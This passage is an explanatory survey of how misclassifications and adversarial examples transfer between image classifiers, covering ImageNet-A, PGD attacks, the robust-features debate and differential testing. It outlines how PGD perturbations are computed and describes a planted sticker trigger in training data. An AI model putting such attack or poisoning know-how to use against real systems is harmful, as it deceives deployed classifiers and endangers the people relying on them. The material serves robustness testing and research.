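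The new scores may also exaggerate the improvement. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warned that models trained on web images may have learned from similar pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the effect of such overlap by removing the training images most like a test set and retraining CLIP. Its score on that test fell more than it did after random removals. Developers, including Perception Encoder's, also track ImageNet-A scores while choosing how to train a model, which can favour choices that suit these photographs.

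A tester could check for this by repeating the original procedure on photographs taken after the new model's training data was collected. The same two ResNets would select the failures, and people would review them. If the new model gets about 93% of these photographs right, the weakness has lessened. If it gets 75%, much of the apparent progress is limited to the old set.

A score of 93.2% leaves about 510 wrong answers. If these include all 127 photographs that the volunteers rejected, about a quarter of the errors come from bad test images.

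The totals also don't show whether the best models now share a new weakness. Perception Encoder's largest model scored 92.6%, or about 555 wrong answers. Those could include all 510 of the other model's errors or none of them, and only results for each photograph would show how many the two models share. Filtering against a newer model can produce a new set of hard images. Taesiri and colleagues collected images that CLIP got wrong at all 324 zoom settings they tried, and leading classifiers of the time with the same input image size scored below 19% on them.

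### Failures found with an image generator

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, looked for weaknesses that they could describe in words. They asked Imagen, which generates images from text, for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and measured how often a ResNet-50 failed on the results. A second program captioned the failures. They then generated new images from those captions and checked whether the failure rate rose above the original rate, which served as a baseline.

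A prediction counted as a failure only if neither the right category nor a close relative was among the classifier's top three answers. By this standard, the ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of flies in general and 4.11% of flies on flowers. It mistook 0.0014% of flies in general for bees, compared with 0.72% of flies on flowers. That is roughly a 500-fold increase, though the error still affected fewer than one in a hundred flies on flowers. Two vision transformers, which have a very different architecture, showed the same tendency more weakly, with 114-fold and 13.5-fold increases.

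Wiles and colleagues produced failures in bulk by captioning the photographs in ImageNet-A and generating up to a thousand images from each caption. They kept 12,332 images that the ResNet-50 misclassified and 9,536 that a vision transformer misclassified, then tested other models on both sets.

| Comparison model | Failure rate on ResNet-50's failures | Failure rate on the transformer's failures |
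|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source model with a new seed | 78% | 77% |
| Three models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet | 39–53% | 50–61% |

About a fifth of the failures didn't recur after a single retraining. The models with larger pretraining shared between half and four fifths of the failures that could be expected to recur, judging by the retrained copies. The baseline failure rate probably explains little of this overlap, since the ResNet-50 failed on less than 1% of plain generated images in the three categories the researchers examined most closely. Captions from ImageNet-A would probably give a higher baseline.

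Larger pretraining seems to have removed some of the weaknesses and left others. One of the three pretrained models had the same architecture as the source transformer, so architecture can't explain why it shared at most 61% of that transformer's failures while the retrained copy shared 77%. In the other comparisons, the pretrained model also differed from the source model in size or design, so the effect of pretraining is harder to isolate.

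The researchers' figures for error consistency, which is the agreement between two models' results after correcting for chance, help to separate these causes. A large convolutional network with the extra pretraining had an agreement of 0.50 with a pretrained transformer, but only 0.36 with a network of the same design that lacked the extra pretraining. For this network, shared pretraining mattered more than shared architecture. Part of the gap may come from accuracy, because the two pretrained models probably had more similar error rates, and similar error rates allow higher agreement.

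In the same figures, the two source models had an agreement of −0.15 because of how the researchers chose the images. They combined the two models' failures, so each model was wrong on every image in its own half of the set. The negative value therefore can't be used to judge whether the models share weaknesses or whether each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Mistakes by the image generator may have inflated the transfer rates. In a check of 2,000 images, Imagen drew the wrong kind of object 1.45% of the time. That is more often than the ResNet-50 failed on plain images of flies, so these errors could account for a noticeable share of the failures.

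Wiles and colleagues also checked whether their descriptions depended on Imagen. They generated 30 images for each description with DALL-E 2, another image generator. The ResNet-50 labelled nine of the flies on flowers "bee" and none of the plain flies. If flowers made no difference, all nine mistakes would fall in the flower group only about one time in a thousand. With a third generator, Stable Diffusion, putting crayfish in a net raised the number of failures from 4 to 16, but putting flies on flowers raised it only from 1 to 2.

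The evidence from real photographs is weaker. The researchers used Google Images to find 30 photographs for each search. The number of flies labelled "bee" rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, and the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net. If the setting made no difference, both bee mistakes would still fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time, and all four fence mistakes would fall in the net group about 6% of the time.

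In a larger check, the researchers downloaded 100 photographs for each search and tested five ResNet-50s trained with different seeds. The networks mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% of robins in flight. Only six of the 36 pairs of descriptions they tried produced the predicted mistake at all. The researchers suggest that 100 photographs were too few to reveal the others. That is plausible for such rare errors, but most of the descriptions remain unconfirmed outside generated images.

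Generated images can't show how common a failure is in real life either. About 9% of the crayfish Imagen generated were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real ones, so a weakness that affects only blue crayfish would look far more important than it is.

### Shared shortcuts and hard inputs

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct. Models trained on the same photographs often learn the same shortcuts. Wiles and colleagues generated an image of a mushroom with a human hand and grass, which a vision transformer labelled "snail". The ten training photographs that the network represented most similarly were all of snails, with similar backgrounds, while the closest training photographs of mushrooms had no hands in them. The network had apparently learned to associate hands and grass with snails.

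A shortcut and a hard input can produce the same transfer rate. A hard input is one where the evidence for the right answer is weak or easy to miss, such as a distant animal at dusk. For example, nine out of ten models might label two photographs of huskies "wolf", one showing the dog clearly in snow and the other showing it far away in poor light. The tester edits both photographs so that the dog stands on grass, without changing the dog. If only one model now mislabels the clear husky but eight still mislabel the distant one, snow caused most of the errors on the first photograph and few of those on the second.

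Same-error transfer can suggest a shared shortcut, because models that rely on the same shortcut tend to give the same wrong answer. But models also make the same error when two categories look alike. A shortcut is more likely if people find the photograph easy to classify, though the models may instead be bad at recognising an unusual pose.

Many failures have both causes. A small or partly hidden object gives a model less information, so the background has more influence on its answer. This may be why cropping ImageNet-A's photographs helped but didn't fix most of the failures.

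Automatic tools for finding shortcuts can miss many of them. Peychev and colleagues attributed an error to a shortcut when the model named an object that was absent from the photograph but often appears alongside the labelled one. By this rule, shortcuts explained at most about 6% of the errors on man-made objects in ImageNet-A. The rule would probably miss a fly labelled "bee" because of a flower, since the flower links the two insects and the model never names it. Even for the best models, all of the study's error categories together explained at most about half of the errors on ImageNet-A.

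Retraining can show that a failure can be fixed without showing what caused it. Wiles and colleagues added four fifths of the vision transformer's failures to its training data. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by only half a point. The network could clearly learn to classify such images. But Imagen had generated both the added images and the test images, often perhaps from the same captions, so the network may have learned how objects look in Imagen's pictures and still rely on the same shortcuts. Testing it on real photographs, with and without the suspected background, would show whether it still does.

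## When the inputs were made by attacking the model

An attack uses the source model to make the failing input, whereas ImageNet-A used ResNets only to help select existing photographs that fooled them. In an attack, a program searches for a small change to an ordinary image that will make the source model misclassify it. The transfer rate therefore depends partly on the models and partly on how the program searched.

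The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the program starts with a photograph of a cat that the source model classifies correctly, and is set to make the model answer "deer". It calculates how brightening or darkening each pixel would change the model's loss for "deer", then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. If a pixel has moved further from its original value than the tester allows, the program brings it back to the limit. It repeats these steps, often between 10 and 100 times. The limit sets the strength of the attack. At 8/255, no pixel can change by more than 8 of its 255 units, which most people would hardly notice. Some attacks have no target and raise the loss for "cat" instead, and some limit the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel.

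An altered image has a failure probability p(x) like any other image, and fresh comparison models can estimate it. But a photograph can have many altered versions that fool the source model, and some are far more likely than others to transfer, meaning that they fool other models too. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes that fooled a convolutional network and were all at right angles to one another, so that none was a variant of another. They found about 15 per image, and only about two of those also fooled a second network. When they changed each image only in the direction that raised the loss fastest, 68% of the altered images transferred.

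### How the search changes the transfer rate

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at strength 16/255 and counted how often other networks put the altered images in the attack's target category. With the usual loss, 9.6% of the images transferred to VGG16, an older convolutional network. When the attack instead raised the ResNet-50's raw score for the target category, 40.0% did. Replacing the source with a ResNet-50 that had received a little adversarial training increased the rate to 78.8%. (*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better.) VGG16 never changed, so none of these rates by itself measures how vulnerable it is.

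The number of attack steps can also affect transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) increased the steps from 1 to 10 in a plain attack on an Inception network, and the altered images fooled other networks less and less often, probably because the later steps fitted details of that one network. When each step also kept some of the previous steps' direction, transfer stayed high. Extra steps don't always reduce transfer, though. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, used a different attack and found that transfer, relative to success on the source model, was highest at 70 steps, the setting that also fooled the source model most often.

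Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the source model. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) tested two of these on CIFAR-10, and the altered images rarely fooled other models. They didn't even fool a version of the source model from 20 training passes earlier. Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues help explain why. For one of their digit networks, an image had to move 1.64 units on average to cross the decision boundary, and a second network's boundary was about 0.32 units from the first. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the first boundary will often fall short of the second. The attacks Tramèr and colleagues used moved images by up to 5 units and usually crossed both.

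An attack that transfers badly on one task may transfer well on another. DeepFool was one of the two attacks that hardly transferred on CIFAR-10, but it was among the three that transferred best in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which tested classifiers that detect intrusions on computer networks. To compare attacks fairly, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* normally makes every example on a ResNet-50, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. A tester comparing models must likewise keep the attack fixed.

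### The argument that attacks exploit real patterns

Transfer may still reveal something about the models, even though the result depends so much on the search. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that standard attacks work largely by altering patterns that really do predict the label.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In a task with two categories, written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

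E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that f tends to be high for one category and low for the other. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test, because a tiny change can add or remove it. Ordinary training only reduces the loss, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as a pair of ears if both predict the label equally well.

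To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong category for each training photograph in CIFAR-10, altered the photograph until an ordinary network put it in that category, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with a clear picture of a cat labelled "deer", for example. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

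If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. It scored 63.3% when the wrong categories were chosen at random. In a harder version, every category had one fixed wrong label, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from what a person sees in those pictures would misclassify nearly all the ordinary photographs, but the new network still got 43.7% right. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%.

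Leaked robust features may partly explain the first of these results. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack may leave faint traces of the target category's robust features, which a new network could learn from. A simple linear classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random version. It scored 6.8%, which is below chance, on the version with fixed labels, so leaked robust features are unlikely to explain the 43.7%.

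On this view, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a change to those features affects all the networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the mislabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This is the pattern the theory predicts, though five architectures are not many. If the theory is right, a high transfer rate on attacked images is evidence of a weakness that ordinary training on such data will keep producing.

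### An attack that fools only one model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that attacks can also find failures that almost no other model shares. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source model f, and then ten more with new seeds, f₁ to f₁₀. Instead of lowering only the source model's loss for the target category, the attack lowered

L(f, x′, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, original label),

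where x′ is the altered image. The first term is low when the source model answers "deer", and the second is low when the ten other networks still answer "cat". Nakkiran then tried the altered images on another newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search.

| Attack | Source model gives the target answer | Fresh model gives the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, strength 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
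| Combined loss, strength 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, limit on total change | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Combined loss, same limit on total change | 99.3% | 1.7% |

This result is convincing because the fresh model also resisted the changes. The ten other networks were bound to look resistant, because the program had chosen changes that did not affect them. The fresh model's resistance shows that the changes exploited something peculiar to the source model. The table counts only cases where a model repeated the source model's error, so the fresh model may have given some other wrong answers.

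Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with fixed wrong labels. A new network trained on images from ordinary PGD at 8/255 got 23.7% of ordinary photographs right. One trained on images from the combined loss got 2.5% right and gave the fixed wrong label 75.9% of the time. This second network had learned from the visible content to call a cat "deer", as it would have from unaltered pictures with the same labels.

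The altered images may still have contained some patterns of the target category, "deer". The second term in the loss also favours changes that make the image look more like a typical cat to a network, and these extra "cat" patterns may have outweighed the "deer" ones. Either way, the source model fails on these images and fresh models hardly ever give the same answer.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contained no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white with a little random noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands very large changes to the images. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 units apart, was enough to change the network's answer on almost every test image.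 The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

This complicates the distinction between a fault and a quirk. The mistake on each of Nakkiran's altered photographs counts as a quirk, since it vanishes when the model is retrained. But the attack worked on 98.6% of photographs, and it would probably work about as well on the retrained model, with different changes. Vulnerability to an attack can therefore be a lasting weakness even when none of the altered photographs fool the retrained model. To test for this, the tester has to attack each retrained copy from scratch and compare the success rates, because running the old images on the new copies won't reveal it.

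In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that adversarial examples of Nakkiran's kind exist. They said they had claimed only that useful features cause some adversarial examples, and that these would remain even if the other causes were removed. They also argued that Nakkiran's experiment adds evidence for the link between transfer and features, because the images that didn't transfer were also useless for training. When they added Nakkiran's images to their plot of the five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line.

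The two sides therefore disagree more about emphasis than about facts. Ordinary PGD tends to find changes that also fool other networks, but a different search on the same model, at the same strength, finds changes that don't.

### Measuring how far other models are affected

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this distinction into a score for individual images. They trained four more copies of the attacked model with new seeds and averaged the probabilities that the copies gave to each category. They then compared the averages before and after the attack:

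score = D(original, altered) / typical D between the two categories.

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two lists of probabilities are. It is 0 when the lists are identical and largest when no category has a nonzero probability in both. The denominator is the average distance between the copies' outputs for unaltered images of the two categories, such as a cat and a deer. Dividing by it adjusts for the larger distances that more confident models produce. If the outputs for an unaltered cat and deer are typically 0.8 apart and the attack moves the output for one cat by 0.04, the score is 0.05. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affected the copies, and a score of 1 means it affected them as much as replacing the cat with a real deer.

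Crawford and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which they attacked with 100-step PGD. They scored only the attacks that succeeded. The last column below is a rough conversion to a share of all test images, based on the model's 94.1% accuracy before the attack.

| Strength | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | Approximate share of all test images |
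|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 18% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 36% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 14% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The share of successful attacks that barely affected the other copies fell from nearly two thirds at 1/255 to almost none at 8/255. Between 1/255 and 3/255, the number of these low-scoring images roughly doubled, and their share fell only because the attack succeeded on about three times as many images. From 3/255 to 8/255, the attack succeeded on nearly every image, so the share fell because the program, allowed to make larger changes, altered the same photographs in ways that affected the copies too.

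Nakkiran produced low-scoring changes for almost every photograph at 8/255, so they still exist at that strength, but ordinary PGD no longer finds them. The strength at which PGD stops finding them also depends on the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 10.3% of successful attacks on a ResNet-18 still scored below 0.10 at 8/255, and the share did not fall to 1.2% until 16/255.

A score above 0.10 doesn't mean the image would fool most other models. If all four copies were certain of "cat" and the attack made just one of them certain of "deer", the score would be above 0.10. In Nakkiran's experiment, only about half of the ordinary PGD images at 8/255 made a fresh network give the target answer. A tester who uses the score should therefore also report the plain transfer rate.

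Crawford and colleagues also found a way to spot many non-transferring examples without other models. They made examples with Nakkiran's method at strength 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that they had used in training. After these changes, the attacked model gave the right answer again for 86% of the images. By contrast, 95% of examples from plain PGD kept the attack's target label. This can serve as a quick first check, but the result depends on how strong the random changes are and on whether the model was trained with them.

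The low-scoring examples seem to have a common cause, even though they don't transfer individually. They lie where the model's loss changes sharply over a short distance. The researchers tried a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that can shift slightly without raising the loss much. With this method, the share of successful attacks at 1/255 that scored below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. So a fix can reduce a whole class of failures, even if checking each one for transfer would suggest it was a quirk.

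### What copies with new seeds leave open

The four copies differed from the attacked model only in their random seeds, so a high score rules out little more than a quirk of one training run. Crawford and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the attack altered patterns in the data, but a peculiarity of ResNet-50 or of the training method could also produce one.

How well adversarial examples transfer between models depends heavily on how the models were trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on labels with networks that first learned from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then had a simple classifier added on top. Adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture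 was the same.

Li and colleagues also made CIFAR-10 training sets that contained mostly robust or mostly non-robust features, and tried four ways of learning from each. With robust features, even the worst of the four reached 79% of the accuracy it had with ordinary images, but with non-robust features the worst reached only 31%. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training than general properties of the images. A tester who finds high transfer among reseeded copies, or even among several architectures, should add a model trained in a different way before blaming the data.

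Transfer between reseeded copies also depends on the task. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to represent more categories than they had internal dimensions, so the categories' representations overlapped and a change aimed at one affected others. When the input patterns occurred independently, each seed arranged the categories differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When patterns tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the categories were linked in a fixed order, the seeds arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. The researchers say that such overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim it is always the cause. Since the transfer rate can vary this much with the data, a tester should measure it on the task at hand instead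 of using a published figure.

### When models have different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues' example of failed transfer shows how two models trained on the same images can have separate weaknesses. They started with handwritten 3s and 7s and trained a linear model, which adds up weighted pixel values, and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

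The researchers then changed two pixels near the centre of every image. In 3s, one pixel was positive and the other negative. In 7s, both were positive or both were negative. Neither pixel alone identifies the digit, so the linear model did not use them. The quadratic model came to rely on their product, which always identifies the digit. A small change to the relation between the two pixels now fooled only the quadratic model, and the usual attack on the linear model no longer fooled the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both models.

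Relying on two pixels is a real fault. It would appear in every quadratic model trained on these images, and removing the pixels would fix it. A tester who compared only against linear models would see no transfer and call it a quirk. The researchers built this dataset to show this, and they left open whether any natural dataset behaves the same way.

Two models can also misclassify the same altered image in different ways. Waseda and colleagues studied images that both models had classified correctly before the attack. When an attack fooled both models, they usually gave the same wrong answer, but a noticeable share of mistakes differed, even between networks with the same architecture and starting parameters. With one attack on STL-10, a set of photographs, the second network gave a different wrong answer on about 20% of the images. Stronger attacks produced more matching mistakes without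 reducing the number of differing ones.

To test whether non-robust features could explain the differing mistakes, the researchers altered each image to make two networks give two different wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, this worked in more than 90% of attempts with a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using one set of wrong answers or the other as labels. New VGG-16 networks scored 54% on ordinary photographs with the first set and 71% with the second, although a ResNet-18 trained on the second scored only 10%, the same as guessing. The altered images therefore contained useful patterns from both wrong categories, and the two networks weighted them differently. A tester who counts only matching answers would miss such cases.

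### Reporting and varying the attack

A transfer rate for attacked images means little without a description of the attack. The tester should report the source model, the loss, the strength and how it was measured, the number of steps, whether the program stopped at the first success, and every other model used in the search. For example, the tester should write "With PGD at 8/255 and ten steps, a fresh ResNet-18 gave the target answer for 52% of the images" rather than "Half of the failures transferred", so that someone else can interpret and check the result.

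Testers should also count failures from attacks separately from failures on ordinary images. Suppose a tester has 100 misclassified photographs, of which 30 transfer to another model, and 900 misclassified attacked images, of which 9 transfer. The combined transfer rate is 3.9%, which obscures the 30% rate for ordinary photographs.

Comparison models must be ones the search did not use, because using a model in the search can raise or lower its transfer rate. Nakkiran's ten networks would have looked almost immune because the search was designed not to fool them. Waseda and colleagues did the opposite by attacking a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together to find changes that would fool both. Of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, the share that also fooled a VGG-16, which the search did not use, rose from about 15% to 35%. But the attack fooled the ResNet-18 on only 60% of images, down from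 92%, so the two transfer rates describe different sets of images.

The tester should run the attack at several strengths, such as 1/255, 3/255 and 8/255, starting from the same photographs each time. At each strength, the tester should run the changed images through a reseeded copy of the source model, a different architecture and a model trained by a different method. Random changes of the same size provide the baseline. If transfer is low at 1/255 and high at 8/255, as Crawford and colleagues' scores suggest it often will be, the tester should report both, since either figure alone would mislead. People should also check that the most strongly changed images still match their labels.

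A second attack with a different loss helps show whether a low transfer rate is due to the models or the attack. If plain PGD hardly transfers but an attack on the raw scores does, as with Springer and colleagues' VGG16, the models share a weakness that PGD mostly missed. If several quite different attacks all fail to transfer at every strength, the other models in the set probably don't share the source model's weaknesses.

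## Reading a low transfer rate

When the comparison models get most of the failing inputs right, the failures may be quirks of the source model, but they still affect anyone who relies on it. Suppose a delivery company runs the same classifier in all its vans, and it reads one particular "no entry" sign as a speed limit. The vans that pass the sign every day will misread it, even if ten comparison models read it correctly.

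A low transfer rate can result from faults in the source model's own data, code or design, because comparison models often come from other organisations and don't share those faults. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the failures are accidents of one training run.

### Faults in one model's data or code

Someone who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the model give an answer of their choice. For example, they might add photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labelled "speed limit". The model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly and does well on ordinary tests. Models trained on other data ignore the sticker, so the failures hardly transfer. A trigger shows up as the same wrong answer on otherwise different images that share a small detail. Covering the detail restores the right answer, and adding it to other images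 makes the model misclassify those too.

Honest labelling mistakes can have a similar effect. Many companies fine-tune a public pretrained model (train it further) on their own private data, and no outside model has learned from the mistakes in that data. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) imitated this kind of fault with handwritten digits. They trained two networks of the same design, one on the original labels and the other with 30% of the 9s relabelled as "1". They then generated images that the first network classified as "9" and the second as "1", and searched the training set for the most similar images. This found 95.6% of the wrong labels, though the paper doesn't report how many good labels the search also picked out. Lopsided confusion, with many 9s classified as "1" but few 1s as "9", is a sign of this kind of fault, because digits that merely look alike tend to be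 confused in both directions.

A preprocessing bug can spoil an image before it reaches the model. Phones often store an upright photograph sideways, with a tag that records which way to turn it. If the source model's code ignores the tag, the model receives a photograph of a cat sideways, while comparison models with their own code receive it upright. The failures then come mostly from one type of device or file, and the model gives the right answer once someone rotates the picture by hand. Retraining would waste time because the fault is in the code.

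Copies of the source model retrained on the same data and run through the same code will repeat all three faults. The failure probability p(x) is then high among the copies and low among outside models. A tester who sees low transfer to outside models should therefore try retrained copies before calling a mistake a quirk.

### Shortcuts that differ between kinds of model

Two models can also learn different shortcuts from the same photographs. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, built a tool called Detect to find such shortcuts. They used it on two classifiers that judge whether a person in a photograph is wearing eyeglasses. One, a convolutional network called ResNet-50, was right 99.70% of the time, and the other, a vision transformer, was right 99.17% of the time.

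Detect starts with a face from an image generator. The generator has thousands of internal settings, many of which each control a single visible trait, such as the eyebrows or the lighting. The tool finds the settings the classifier is most sensitive to and changes them one at a time. If a change lowers the classifier's raw score for its answer by more than 40%, the tool records the setting as influential. An AI model that handles both images and text compares the pictures before and after the change and judges whether it affected the glasses. If the glasses were unaffected, the classifier was relying on something irrelevant.

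About 65% of the ResNet-50's influential settings related to whether the person wore glasses, compared with 41% of the transformer's. Among irrelevant traits, the ResNet-50 reacted to frame style, eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer reacted more to face width and lighting. If a tester found that the transformer failed on badly lit faces and compared it only with the ResNet-50, they might see little transfer and dismiss a weakness that would recur on other badly lit faces. A tester can recognize this kind of fault by finding a trait that the failing images share and that also misleads new copies of the same architecture.

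The study tested only one model of each kind and trained them differently, so it can't establish that architecture caused the difference. The researchers fine-tuned the whole ResNet-50 on the face photographs, but froze the transformer's pretrained layers and trained only a small classifier on top. They suggest that freezing the layers may have made the transformer depend more on incidental cues. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training several copies of each model in the same way. A large drop in score also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, so some of these shortcuts may rarely cause mistakes.

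### Differential testing

Software testers have long treated disagreement between programs as a sign of a fault. In differential testing, they give the same input to several programs that should do the same job, such as C compilers, and investigate whenever the outputs differ. They don't have to work out the right output in advance, which saves a lot of labelling.

Pei and colleagues applied this to neural networks. Their program, DeepXplore, starts with an image that all the networks put in the same category, c, and picks one network at random. It then alters the image step by step to increase

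(sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ × (the chosen network's probability for c),

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The search stops when the chosen network gives a different answer from the rest. A further term rewards images that activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive, so that the tests don't all expose the same problem. The tester can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as making the whole picture darker. In one case, a slightly darker picture of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, when it had correctly steered left before.

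The program found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of three well-known networks, starting from 2,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. These disagreements can't measure transfer between the same networks, because the search looks for images that the other networks still get right. The search method itself produces low transfer, as it did in Nakkiran's attack.

Pei and colleagues also found that the method works less well on very similar networks. When two networks' training sets differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 images, it took an average of 257 steps to find one.

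More recent tools produce large numbers of disagreements. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, compress an image into a short code, move it part of the way towards the code of an image from another category, and turn the result back into a picture. Out of 10,000 such pictures of each kind, two networks disagreed on 2,756 handwritten digits, 4,726 items of clothing and 4,991 house numbers.

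The networks disagreed far more often on the generated images than on ordinary ones. The two digit-recognition networks were wrong on 0.96% and 1.33% of ordinary test digits, so they disagreed on at most about 2.3% of those, compared with 28% of the generated ones. But the researchers counted every disagreement as a fault without checking whether the picture still had a clear right answer. The tool finds more disagreements when it moves the code further, but the pictures also become less like the originals, so some of the disagreements may not be faults.

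### Why the two methods don't contradict each other

A failure that only one model makes counts as a discovery in differential testing but as a probable quirk in transfer analysis. The worked example of 5,000 photographs shows how both readings can be reasonable. The source and comparison models each made 400 mistakes. Both misclassified 120 of the same photographs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 84 of these.

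Differential testing flags the 280 photographs that only the source model got wrong, the 280 that only the comparison model got wrong, and the 36 on which they gave different wrong answers. It finds 316 of the source model's 400 mistakes without using any labels. It misses the other 84 because the two models agree on them, and these are the mistakes most likely to come from a fault that many models share. Transfer analysis finds those 84, but it needs labelled photographs.

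A low transfer rate is no reason to doubt that a mistake is real. The rate is evidence of how widely models share the cause of the mistake, and it doesn't measure how much harm the mistake does. If models disagree about a photograph that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or whether the cause affects any other photograph.

Pei and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't find a mistake that every model makes. They thought this hardly mattered in practice, because separately built networks were unlikely to make the same mistake. The shared failures on ImageNet-A suggest that they were too optimistic. The methods work better together, since a tester can use differential testing to find suspicious inputs with little effort, have people label them, and then run the source model's real failures on fresh models.

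### When the training process is the fault

Failures that don't transfer even to retrained copies are quirks by definition, but a large number of them can reveal a fault in the training process. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests. These models may behave very differently in new conditions, and something as arbitrary as the random seed determines which one the engineers get.

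The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. But two of these networks typically gave different answers on 16% of ordinary photographs, and on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large as on ordinary images. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict their accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the network that scored best on the usual test wouldn't have helped.

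Even a model's use of a shortcut can depend on its random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly each model associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between the strength of these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although the models differed only in their seeds.

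A mathematical result in the same paper shows how a general weakness can produce failures that don't transfer. The researchers analysed simple networks whose first layer is random and whose second layer learns from data. For any one network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected another network made the same way. Every network of this kind is vulnerable to some shift of its own, so each failure looks like a quirk even though the networks share the weakness, as with Nakkiran's altered photographs.

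To detect this, the tester should count how often each copy fails in the difficult conditions, as well as checking whether the copies fail on the same images. Suppose a classifier and its five retrained copies each misclassify 5% of clear photographs and 30% of foggy ones. On the foggy photographs that the original gets wrong, a copy fails 35% of the time. That is only five points above the copies' overall failure rate in fog, so nearly all the failures look like quirks. But whichever copy the company uses will still misclassify 30% of foggy photographs. The engineers need to change the training, perhaps by adding foggy photographs, because a new seed wouldn't lower the failure rate.

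D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for the final stage of training. The classifiers' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital that bought that type of camera could get a better or worse classifier by chance, and the standard test wouldn't show which it had.

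### Arbitrary decisions about people

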